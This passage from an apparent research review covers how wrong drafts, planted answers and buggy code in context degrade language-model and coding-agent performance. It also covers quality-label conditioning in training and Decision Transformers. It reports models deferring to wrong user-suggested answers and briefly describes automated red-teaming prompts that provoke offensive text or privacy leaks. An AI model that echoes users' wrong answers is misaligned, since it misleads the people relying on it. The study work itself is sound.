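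| Nemotron-7B | 67.8% | 52.4% | 56.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 30.8% |

Labelling the draft as wrong helped the Nemotron and Qwen3 models, but they all still scored lower than they did without a draft. It had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B much worse, which we would not expect from either copying or skill inference. On the general-knowledge questions, five of the six models did better with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. Those questions are multiple-choice, so the label rules out one option.

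Cheng and colleagues also analyzed just the attempts in which a model had declared the draft incorrect. In these attempts, the Nemotron models did better on all four mathematics sets than they had without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse. For some models, much of the loss may therefore come from accepting a wrong solution as right. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is biased in the models' favor, because a model is more likely to spot the error when it is already on the way to solving the problem.

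They also fine-tuned a model to recover from bad context, an experiment much like the one missing from the Codex study. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half of them with wrong drafts. In those, the model finds the error and then solves the problem from scratch without mentioning the draft again. On AIME 2024, its score after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, most of the way back to 51.9%. On the other three mathematics sets it gained only two to seven points, and it became worse at using correct drafts. GPT-OSS-20B plainly had the ability, since it solved many of these problems with no draft, but this amount of training did not make it use that ability reliably after a wrong one.

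Skill inference is a weak explanation for contextual drag. The drafts came from strong models working on problems that strong models often get wrong, so a mistake in a draft is little evidence that its author is bad at math. A predictor that updated by Bayes' rule should hardly change its estimate of the author's skill, yet GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2024 fell by two-thirds. A better test of skill inference would show the model a wrong solution to a different problem, as the Codex experiment did. The model would then have nothing to reuse, so a large drop in its score would be hard to attribute to copying.

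### Why reasoning helps in one case and not the other

The Qwen3 models stayed accurate after a history of wrong sums in one study, but their accuracy fell sharply after one wrong draft in the other. The mistakes played different roles in the two studies. In the running sum, the errors were on past steps, and the model could do the new addition without looking at them. A wrong draft offers an answer to the same question the model faces, and the prompt includes an instruction to read it closely. Reasoning seems to protect a model much more when it lets the model set the bad context aside than when the model has to work through it. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since a single addition is easier to redo from scratch than a competition problem.

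In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful passages into the unfinished reasoning of five DeepSeek R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and let the models continue. Some passages contained reasoning about a completely different question. The models usually recognized such a passage as irrelevant when asked about it, but they tended to continue it when it appeared in their own reasoning, and their scores dropped sharply.

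Larger models recovered less well than smaller ones from short irrelevant passages, each the first tenth of a train of thought about another question. Such passages are no sign of low ability, so a harmful effect can grow with model size even when the model isn't inferring skill. This weakens one of the better arguments for interpreting the Codex and running-sum results as skill inference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a passage helped considerably when the passage contained a wrong solution to the right question, but scores stayed well below those of models that started from scratch.

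Extra context may also do harm simply by making a model check less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took reasoning that models had produced after a long input, added an instruction to check everything again, and let the models continue with or without the long input. Without it, they checked the same reasoning at greater length and gave better final answers. Some of the loss in contextual drag could have this cause, since a draft lengthens the prompt. Length can't be the only cause, because correct drafts generally raised scores, but a correct draft also contains the answer, which could hide any harm from the added length.

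Reasoning also helps models recover more on some tasks than on others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper describes as pattern matching, the chat models recovered more often and scored higher.

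### One wrong answer, repeated

In ordinary conversations, a user often suggests a wrong answer, or a model gives one and nobody objects. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied both cases in ten models. The title refers to a model settling on the answers already in its context. On 43 problems about shapes and space, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 39% on average after a user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% after wrong answers that appeared to be the model's own. Most of the ten models don't reason at length before answering, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning was limited to 2,048 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about how well reasoning protects against wrong answers in the context.

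Nam and colleagues also report large losses on coding problems, but they tested each model on 50 problems it had failed on its first try. The losses therefore apply to problems at the edge of a model's ability, and the models' scores are not comparable with each other.

Their clearest evidence about the cause comes from testing seven small open-weight models on hard four-option science questions. They picked one of the three wrong options at random and presented it as the model's answer in several earlier turns. By chance, about a third of a model's later mistakes would match that option. After five such turns, 65% to 94% of the mistakes matched it, depending on the model. A model that had only inferred a weak author should spread its mistakes over all the wrong options, especially those that tempt weak students, but these models mostly repeated the option they had been shown.

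Models stuck to earlier correct answers just as they did to mistakes. In one coding problem, the program must determine whether a single swap can put three shuffled letters into the order "abc". Nam and colleagues showed models an odd but valid solution that lists all six possible orders with the answer to each. Claude reproduced it exactly, although its own first solution had counted how many letters were out of place. On three of the five problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts after five turns with a sample solution. The model had no error to infer anything from, so this looks like copying, or like deference to what the conversation had apparently settled.

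Training can reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to small models, with wrong answers planted in the prompts. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B answered 72% of the questions in a school science test correctly before training, 14% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 92% after training with planted errors. So rewarding right answers can make a model more suggestible, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that reinforcement learning protected the Qwen3 models in the running sum. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a related method in which reasoning models practice recovering from errors by continuing from the openings of failed solutions during training.

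The models that Nam and colleagues trained did not reliably get better at correcting themselves over successive attempts. Ignoring a planted error only restores what a model could already do, but correcting its own error may require it to solve a problem it has just failed.

### Coding agents that build on their own work

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on its own, so its mistakes stay in the project after the conversation ends. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects later work in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Each task began in a fresh session, so the agent could learn about its past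 work only from the code. It succeeded at a task if its code passed hidden tests.

Five coding systems, each running on GPT-5.6-Luna and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 such pairs. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Chance variation between runs is an unlikely cause, because on the first task, where both versions started from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The loss also grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

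Pan and colleagues divided the pairs by whether the agent's own code still passed the tests for earlier tasks, and found that most of the loss came from pairs where the code was already broken.

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Change in later tasks solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −9.7 to −5.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | −4.0 to +1.1 |
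| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −7.2 to −4.1 |

Weighted by the number of pairs, the broken starting points account for about nine-tenths of the total loss. In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next task began without a change it may have needed. Agents could not see the hidden tests that revealed the damage, and they almost never repaired it. Only 1.9% of the tasks that began from broken code ended with all the tests so far passing, compared with 23.7% when the agents did the same tasks from the developers' code.

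In one case, an agent carried a fault from one coding task into the next. It had to add a function to the library python-unidiff that reads a set of changes from a piece of text. It split the text in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. Its next task was to make another part of the library accept text. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it found its earlier method, reused it and failed again. Copying the method was sensible if one assumes that the existing code works.

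These results give little support to skill inference. If agents took their own coding style as a sign of a weak programmer and lowered their standard to match, they should do worse even when the code passes its tests, but any such effect was too small to detect. However, working code is hardly evidence of a weak programmer. Broken code is a better test, but an agent can fail there because it builds on a fault, without inferring anything about who wrote it. Of the 200 later tasks in the collection, 55 did not depend on the earlier ones. If faults elsewhere in the project also lowered success on those tasks, skill inference would be a more plausible explanation than a broken starting point.

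## Training on quality labels and asking for the best label

Chen and colleagues proposed training on labels such as "high quality" to remedy Codex's tendency to write worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples. Such a label contains no code, so if it changes the quality of the output, the model can't simply have copied code from the prompt. The proposal drew on CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues built in 2019. They put a "control code", such as the source of the text, in front of each training document, and could then steer the model by starting a prompt with one of the codes.

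### Labelling poor data instead of deleting it

The method has four steps:

1. Score every document, or every line, with some measure of quality, such as a set of tests or an automatic classifier.
2. Turn the score into a token, for example "good" above a threshold and "bad" below it, and put the token in front of the text.
3. Train the model on all the text, good and bad.
4. When using the model, start the prompt with the "good" token.

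By Bayes' rule, the model should then produce text with the probability

p(text | good) = p(text) × p(good | text) / p(good)

This is also the distribution of text in a corpus with everything bad deleted. A perfect predictor with unlimited data would therefore do no better with labels than with deletion. Real models have limited data, though, and can learn a lot from poor examples. A buggy function still shows the language's syntax and the names of library functions, and most of its lines may be right. Wrong and right solutions to the same problem can also show a model which details matter.

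In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) add that good text is already scarce and that deleting much of the training data makes the rest less diverse, which can make a model less robust.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by training on all the data first and then on a selected subset. Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on only correct, standalone functions, and its single-attempt score on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. Codex had already learned what it could from the poor code. But standalone functions resemble HumanEval problems more closely than ordinary repository files do, so correctness may account for only part of the gain.

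### What different labels can elicit

In the earlier example with careful, ordinary and careless programmers (bug rates of 5%, 20% and 50%), the expected bug rate depends heavily on what the label measures. The table gives this rate for a perfect predictor when the prompt contains only the best label.

| What the best label means | Expected bug rate |
|---|---|
| No label | 26% |
| Tidy formatting, equally common in all three groups | 26% |
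| Popular: 40% of careful authors' files, 20% of ordinary ones, 10% of careless ones | 19% |
| Passes tests that miss 30% of bugs | 9.5% |
| Written by a careful author | 5% |
| Passes tests that catch every bug | 0% |

Asking for correct code lowers the bug rate below that of the best author if the correctness labels are perfect. Each label applies to a single function rather than a person, so it selects correct functions from every author, and even careless authors get half their functions right. But a label only specifies what kind of program to write. If a real model can't work out the solution, asking for a correct program will at best produce one that looks correct.

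### Correctness: AlphaCode

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, was trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a training set of 13,328 contest problems with hundreds of human submissions each, about 64% of them wrong. Deleting the wrong submissions would have removed most of the data, so DeepMind kept them and added labels. Above each problem it put the difficulty rating, tags for the kinds of algorithm that might help, the programming language, and either "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION". On new problems, the prompt always asked for a correct solution. The software picked the rating and tags at random, because contestants don't see the real ones during a contest.

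AlphaCode writes many programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits at most ten of the rest. DeepMind added its training improvements one at a time to a version with about a billion parameters. The table shows the share of 117 problems solved before and after DeepMind added the correctness label.

| Programs written per problem | Before | After | Gain |
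|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% | +3.8 points |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% | +2.9 points |
| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% | +0.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% | +0.8 points |

The gain is clear at 1,000 and 10,000 programs, but the confidence intervals overlap at the two larger counts. We would expect this from elicitation. The step seems to make correct programs more common among the samples without enabling the system to solve many new problems, so it helps less when the system can search through a million attempts.

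However, in this step DeepMind also trained a small additional network to judge, from the model's internal state, whether a submission was correct. This training may have improved the model even without a label in the prompt.

Changing the label in a trained model's prompt is a better test of the label's effect. When DeepMind asked for an "INCORRECT SOLUTION", AlphaCode solved fewer problems with ten submissions, but no fewer when every program it wrote counted as a submission. DeepMind suggests that the model wrote more programs that passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones. Leaving the label out lowered both solve rates slightly, but not significantly. The gain that can clearly be attributed to the label is therefore smaller than the gain in the table.

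The "incorrect" label also doesn't mean the programmer was weak, because good programmers submit many near misses in contests. A model that imitates near misses will sometimes get the answer right.

The difficulty rating is closer to a sign of skill, since strong programmers are more likely to attempt hard problems. Low ratings generally worked better for AlphaCode, though high ratings were relatively more useful on hard problems. If the rating had acted as a sign of skill, a high rating should have helped on all problems. The results fit a simpler explanation, that the rating indicates how complicated the program should be.

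The tags affected the choice of algorithm. On one problem about prime numbers, the model found 29 correct solutions with the tag "number theory" and 9 with "brute force", out of 2,048 attempts each. Over the whole problem set, however, much of the tags' benefit came from their variety rather than their accuracy. The model solved 13.5% of problems with random tags that changed with every attempt, 13.3% with the true tags, and 11.9% with random tags that stayed the same for all attempts at a problem.

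### Popularity: StarCoder

*StarCoder* (2023) describes an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters whose training data included a popularity label. Users of the code-hosting site GitHub can star projects they like, and the developers sorted projects' star counts into five groups, from 0 to more than 1,000. They added the group to the start of a file with a probability of 20%, and independently did the same with the file name and the project name. Because each label was usually missing, the model could also work without it.

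Stars are a loose measure of quality because developers can star a project for reasons that don't require reading its code. In a survey reported in *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 52.5% of developers said they had starred a project because they liked it, 51.1% to find it again later, and 36.7% because they used it.

*SantaCoder* (2023), a smaller predecessor, tested four ways of filtering its training data. Keeping only projects with at least five stars made the model significantly worse at writing code from a description. This may be because the filter removed too much data, in which case labeling projects by stars would avoid the problem by keeping them all. But popular projects may also contain less of the short, self-contained code that such tests require, and then asking for code with 1,000 stars could lower the score too.

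StarCoder's best-known gain from prompting came from different text. Clay (2023) recounts in a blog post that the model tended to write comments such as "Solution here" on HumanEval problems. The developers added a file name that suggested a folder of solutions and a comment announcing "the correct implementation of the code exercise". The score rose from 33.6% to 40.8%, according to results that Clay reproduces. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the prompt lowered the score from 52.7% to 49.5%. If the prompt had raised the model's estimate of the author's skill, both scores should have improved. More likely, it made the model write a solution where it would otherwise have left a placeholder.

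### Tone and style: labelling against deletion

Korbak and colleagues compared labelling text by quality with deleting the low-quality text. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following PEP 8, the style guide for Python. They scored each sentence or line with an automatic tool and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. They trained other models only on the documents with the best scores, repeating these several times to reach the same number of tokens.

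Training with labels cut average toxicity to about a thirteenth. A classifier gave text from an ordinarily trained model an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and text from the labelled model 0.0011. Using quality scores early in training also helped. On personal information, the labelled model scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for the best model that used quality scores only in the second half of its training.

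Code was the exception, as deletion led to fewer style violations and better correctness than labelling. With 100 attempts per HumanEval problem, only the model trained on selected code matched the ordinarily trained model. The labelled model did worse than the ordinary one, even though the prompt asked for "good" code.

One reason is that "good" meant well formatted. A program with perfect spacing can return the wrong answer, so the label didn't push the model toward correct code. This explains why the score didn't rise, but not why it fell.

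The tokens themselves may have caused the fall. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, explains that the HumanEval prompt began with a "good" token and the software then blocked the model from generating more. In the training code, such tokens came before individual lines, so a long function without them would have been unlike the code the model was trained on. The thesis gives a similar explanation for the labelled models' worse results on another measure of ability, how well they predicted text written by GPT-3.

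A third option is to rewrite poor code. In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied "code smells", signs of poor design such as confusing names or overlong lists of parameters. Code with smells usually runs but is hard to maintain. They found more than 200,000 smells in 450,000 Python functions, and about two-thirds of the smells broke naming rules. A language model rewrote the functions and removed 91.6% of the smells.

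Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned two code models on the cleaned collection. DeepSeek-V2 produced 79.6% fewer code smells than before, and Qwen-Coder produced 83.1% fewer. Some of that drop could come from fine-tuning on this kind of function, cleaned or not. Qwen-Coder also improved by up to 12.2% at completing code, but the researchers sometimes tested it on cleaned code too, which may be easier to complete.

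Rewriting poor code keeps its content, and the user doesn't have to remember to ask for the good version. But rewriting can break the code. On 50 projects with tests, the rewritten code was correct 91.3% of the time. A label leaves the original code unchanged, so a scoring mistake does much less harm.

### Can a label outweigh bad context?

When the prompt already contains buggy code, a label on the next function should be able to help even if a label on the whole file does not. In the worked example, an unreliable "careful author" label at the top of the file made no difference once three buggy functions followed it. A label on the next function alone is consistent with those earlier bugs, since careless authors also write correct functions. Asking for a function that passes the tests lowers the chance of a bug from 47% to 21% when the tests miss 30% of bugs.

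Korbak and colleagues found that labels on single sentences or lines worked substantially better than labels on whole documents, which fits this reasoning. They also tested their models against prompts that another language model wrote to provoke offensive text or leaks of personal information, using the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the labelled models still did better than ordinary ones, by up to a factor of ten. But their scores kept getting worse each round with no sign of levelling off, so the label only partly protected them. The experiment is also only loosely comparable to the Codex one, because it measured tone, privacy and style, not bugs.

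### Source: web addresses

A web address identifies where a text came from, and the model has to learn what that implies about quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. The final stage is necessary because a model that saw addresses throughout training did worse than an ordinary model when the prompt had no address, averaging 50.3% rather than 55.7% on ten question-answering tests.

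With the final stage, a model of 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% without any web address in the prompt. An ordinary model needed 50% more data to do as well. A model trained on the best 70% of a larger pool of documents averaged 56.0%, but this isn't a fair comparison of labelling and deletion, because the same classifier had already filtered the collection once. Gao and colleagues don't claim that labels generally work better than selection.

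The method separates the effect of training with labels from the effect of asking for a good label. Training with labels raised the average by one point. Adding an invented web address that suited each test, such as one for a made-up quiz site, raised it by another half a point, to 57.2%. The same addresses made almost no difference to the ordinary model.

The prompts in these tests contained five worked examples. Without examples, the choice of address mattered more, as the scores on four of the tests show.

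| Website named in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

This looks like inference about how knowledgeable the source is, but a trivia site also suggests a format of short questions and factual answers. If format explains much of the gain, the address should help less once the prompt contains worked examples. The gain was much smaller with five examples, which supports this explanation. A fairer test would compare a reliable trivia site with an unreliable one. The losses from naming 4chan are small for tests of about 1,000 questions, and some could be chance.

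The gain from training doesn't depend on the meaning of the addresses. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the model again averaged 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked about as well. Marking which documents belong together seems to be enough. The model may then learn which groups to give more weight, or it may organize what it learns better without distinguishing good documents from bad. Gao and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

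Labels may also weaken a model's ability to infer such things from the text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial text generated by formal grammars, so the researchers knew the hidden properties of every document. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. This is a plausible drawback of the method, since learning to infer a property from the text helps a model less when a label already provides it.

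Training design could reduce that drawback. Korbak and colleagues trained their models to predict the "good" and "bad" tokens as well as the text, so the models had to estimate the quality of each line from the lines before it. Gao and colleagues did not train their model to predict the addresses, because doing so had slightly lowered its scores in early trials.

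## Decision Transformers and the return they are asked for

A quality label on a document usually has only a few values, such as "good" and "bad". In games and robotics, the label can be an exact number because every attempt ends with a score. A Decision Transformer is a model trained on recorded attempts and their scores, and the user runs it by specifying the score they want. Researchers also know what produced the recordings, so they can separate inference about skill from simple selection of good examples more easily than they can with public code.

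### Learning from a fixed record

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The rewards from one episode, such as a single game, add up to the return. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Most agents improve their policy by trial and error.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't learn by trial and error. It must learn a better policy than the behaviour policy, which is the one that produced the episodes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the example of a hospital that has years of treatment records but can't assign doses at random to find the best one.

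The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state, so it copies bad actions along with good ones. Most other methods estimate each action's value, which is the return expected after taking it, and choose the action with the highest estimate. This is risky offline because some actions never occur in the data, so their estimates are guesses, and choosing the highest estimate favours guesses that are too high. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard method of this kind, therefore lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

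### The target as an input

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, avoided value estimates altogether and treated the problem like text prediction. They wrote each episode as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

The return-to-go R̂ₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. If the rewards are 0, 2, 0 and 3, the returns-to-go are 5, 5, 3 and 3. These labels can be computed only after the episode is over.

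The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads the last 30 steps in most of the Atari video games they used, and 50 in Pong, and predicts the next action. When the actions are separate choices, such as buttons, the training loss is

L = −Σ log π(aₜ | the recent sequence up to R̂ₜ and sₜ)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action. Neither loss rewards a high score. The model learns to predict clumsy moves in low-scoring episodes just as carefully as good moves in high-scoring ones.

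Running the trained model takes a simple loop:

1. The user sets a target return, and the environment supplies the first state.
2. The model chooses an action.
3. The environment returns a reward and the next state.
4. The software subtracts the reward from the target, and the loop goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

An agent with a target of 5 that has already earned 2 continues with a target of 3, so the target means the same thing as it did in training.

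The idea came from upside-down reinforcement learning, which takes a desired return and produces an action, rather than predicting the return from an action as standard methods do. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) trained agents on commands that specified both a return and the number of steps to earn it in. The agents collected their own data, starting with random actions. After each round of training, the researchers set a target return between the average of the best episodes so far and one standard deviation above it, then added the new episodes to the data. Chen, Lu and colleagues used a fixed dataset instead, and gave the model a much longer history.

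### What the target does to the policy

With unlimited data and perfect training, the model learns how often the behaviour policy took action a in state s in episodes that went on to earn return g. If β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes the action, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes conditioning on a return as re-weighting the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy took an action 20% of the time, and a return of 50 followed in 30% of those cases but in 10% of all cases. With a target of 50, the model takes the action 20% × 30% / 10% = 60% of the time. An action that the behaviour policy never took keeps a probability of zero.

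This is the previous section's formula for quality labels, with an exact score in place of "good", and it has no term for skill. If the data came from both strong and weak players, a high score is more likely to have come from a strong player, so a high target makes the model imitate strong players. If all the data came from one player, a high target makes the model imitate that player on the occasions when they happened to choose well.

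### How closely the agent follows its target

Chen, Lu and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and found that it correlated highly with the achieved return on every task they tested. The two matched almost exactly in Pong and in two simulated robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker. In the submarine game Seaquest, the model could exceed the best episode in its data when given a higher target. But its average score in Seaquest was only 2.5, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player 100, so this does not show that a high target can produce expert play from poor data.

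Srivastava and colleagues had found a similar correlation, about 0.98, in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Although most episodes late in training had returns near the maximum, the agent could still produce low returns on request, which some of their other agents could not do.

Asking for a higher return than the data contains usually fails. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the target up to about the highest return in the dataset and then drops sharply. The size of the drop depends on the data and the network's design.

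Some models barely respond to the target. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a Decision Transformer on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and found that it earned far more than the target at every setting they tried. They also examined the model's attention scores, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. In the first layer, the state tokens got most of the attention and the return tokens got very little.

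Attention scores are only indirect evidence of what drives an output, but results from a redesigned model support the diagnosis. Tanaka and colleagues fed the returns in through a separate path, so that the network had to use them when processing states and actions. The average gap between target and achieved return shrank by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games. Srivastava and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2019. Their agents gave very inconsistent results when the command was appended to the state, and became more reliable once the command could rescale signals inside the network.

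Tanaka and colleagues want this control partly so that game developers can match computer opponents to players of different levels. A low return doesn't guarantee an opponent that plays like a beginner, though. An agent could reach a low target by playing badly throughout, as a simulated weak player should, or by playing well and then wasting time. The loop makes uneven play more likely, because an agent that earns its whole target early continues with a target of zero and from then on imitates episodes that earned nothing more.

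### Good play learned from random actions

Chen, Lu and colleagues also trained the model using only episodes from an agent with no skill, which acted at random. In their Key-to-Door task, an agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door. It earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key at the start. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

| Method | 1,000 training episodes | 10,000 training episodes |
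|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Cloning only the successful episodes | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Cloning all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Random actions | 3.1% | 3.1% |

This can't be skill inference, because no skilled author contributed to the data. In a simplified version of the task, an agent succeeds only if it gets five two-way choices right, and it makes each choice by tossing a coin. It succeeds on average once in 32 attempts, or 3.1% of the time. Every choice in the successful episodes was right, so a model that imitates only those episodes always succeeds. For the same reason, the model with perfect correctness labels outperforms the best programmer in the earlier example.

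Cloning only the best episodes worked as well on average as the Decision Transformer across eight robot datasets, which suggests that the target return did little more on these tasks than select good data. Chen, Lu and colleagues cloned the best-scoring tenth of each dataset and got an average score of 56.7, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 39.5 for cloning everything. (The eight Decision Transformer scores in their table average 54.9, not 56.1, but that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

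Selection worked much less well on Atari, where the training data was only 1% of a large collection of recorded play. The next table includes two more models for comparison. One was given the recent history but no target, which is ordinary cloning, and the other was given the target but only the current step.

| Game | Target and history | History, no target | Target, no history | Cloning the best tenth |
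|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Cloning the best tenth of the data was the worst or joint worst method in three of the four games. When data is scarce, the model still learns how a game works from low-scoring episodes. The target return helped less consistently. It clearly raised the score in Pong but did not raise it in Qbert. The large gain in Breakout is uncertain because scores varied widely across only three training runs.

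### What the history adds

Removing the history lowered scores more than removing the target return in all four games. In Pong, the score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 when the model received only the current step, even with the target. This is surprising because each state already combined several recent frames, which is normally enough to show where the ball is going.

Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that the history lets the model identify which policy produced the actions. The recordings came from an agent at many stages of its training, so they include policies ranging from weak to strong. Identifying the policy would be close to inferring skill. It would also make the model vulnerable to its own mistakes, as in the running-sum experiment, because a few bad moves early in a game would look like a weak policy's play.

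They also mention the possibility that a longer history just makes training work better. One could test the two explanations by starting the model from the same game position with the same target, after a history of either strong or weak play. If the model uses the history to identify the policy, it should play worse after the weak history.

The history of earlier steps isn't always so important. Rawat describes RvS, a simpler method from Emmons and colleagues in which a small network takes only the current state and the target as input. RvS matched the Decision Transformer on most of the robot tasks, so most of the benefit there seems to come from conditioning on the return rather than from the transformer.

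### When a high return means luck

A model can repeat the lucky choices of the random agent in Key-to-Door, but it can't repeat luck that came from the environment. Suppose a safe action always returns 6, a gamble returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, and the behaviour policy chose each half the time. The formula then gives the following results.

| Target return | Chance of gambling | Average return |
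|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary cloning) | 50% | 3.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 6 | 0% | 6 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

Every episode with a return of 10 was a gamble, so a model given a target of 10 gambles every time and gets an average return of 1. A target of 0 produces the same policy. More data doesn't help, because the model has already learned the right probabilities. The user has asked for the action people took when they got 10, but it would be more useful to ask for the action with the highest average return.

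A target of 6 solves the problem here, but sometimes no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example, shown here with specific numbers. Suppose a good action wins a prize 90% of the time and a bad one wins it 10% of the time, but the behaviour policy took the good action in only 10% of episodes. Wins after the good action then make up 9% of all episodes (10% × 90%), and so do wins after the bad action (90% × 10%). If the user asks for a win, the model therefore chooses the good action only half the time and wins 50% of its episodes, although always choosing the good action would win 90%. Asking for a loss, the only other possible target, gives a worse result.

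Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that trained models do make this mistake. In a small gambling task with a safe action worth 1, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 even with the best target they could find. They also tested a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by making a tile of 128. The Decision Transformer won about 57% of games whether it was trained on all 5 million recorded steps or only 5% of them, while CQL won 70%.

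They point out that standard tests had hidden the problem, because Atari games and simulated robots involve almost no chance. Srivastava and colleagues had already warned that when chance plays a part, an episode that fulfils a command may not show the best way to fulfil it. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) identifies a further risk in such environments, which is that learning can fail to converge when agents keep training on their own episodes.

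Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing the goal gives no extra information about how the environment will behave. A return of 10 in the gambling example fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble was won.

Their remedy, called ESPER, trains the model on average returns instead of actual ones. It sorts episodes into groups so that an episode's group doesn't help to predict chance events, then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the example, one group would contain all the safe choices, labelled 6, and another all the gambles, labelled 1, whether they won or lost. A user who asks for the highest label gets the safe action. ESPER won 81% of its games of 2048. But it depends on learning to predict the environment well, and Paster and colleagues note that its grouping step can be sensitive to training settings.

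### When the model can deliver what the user asks for

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds under three conditions. The requested return must occur in the data with a probability of at least α from every starting state. The environment must be nearly deterministic, departing from its usual response to an action with a probability of at most ε. And the target must fall by exactly the reward earned at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer's loop. For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

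ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

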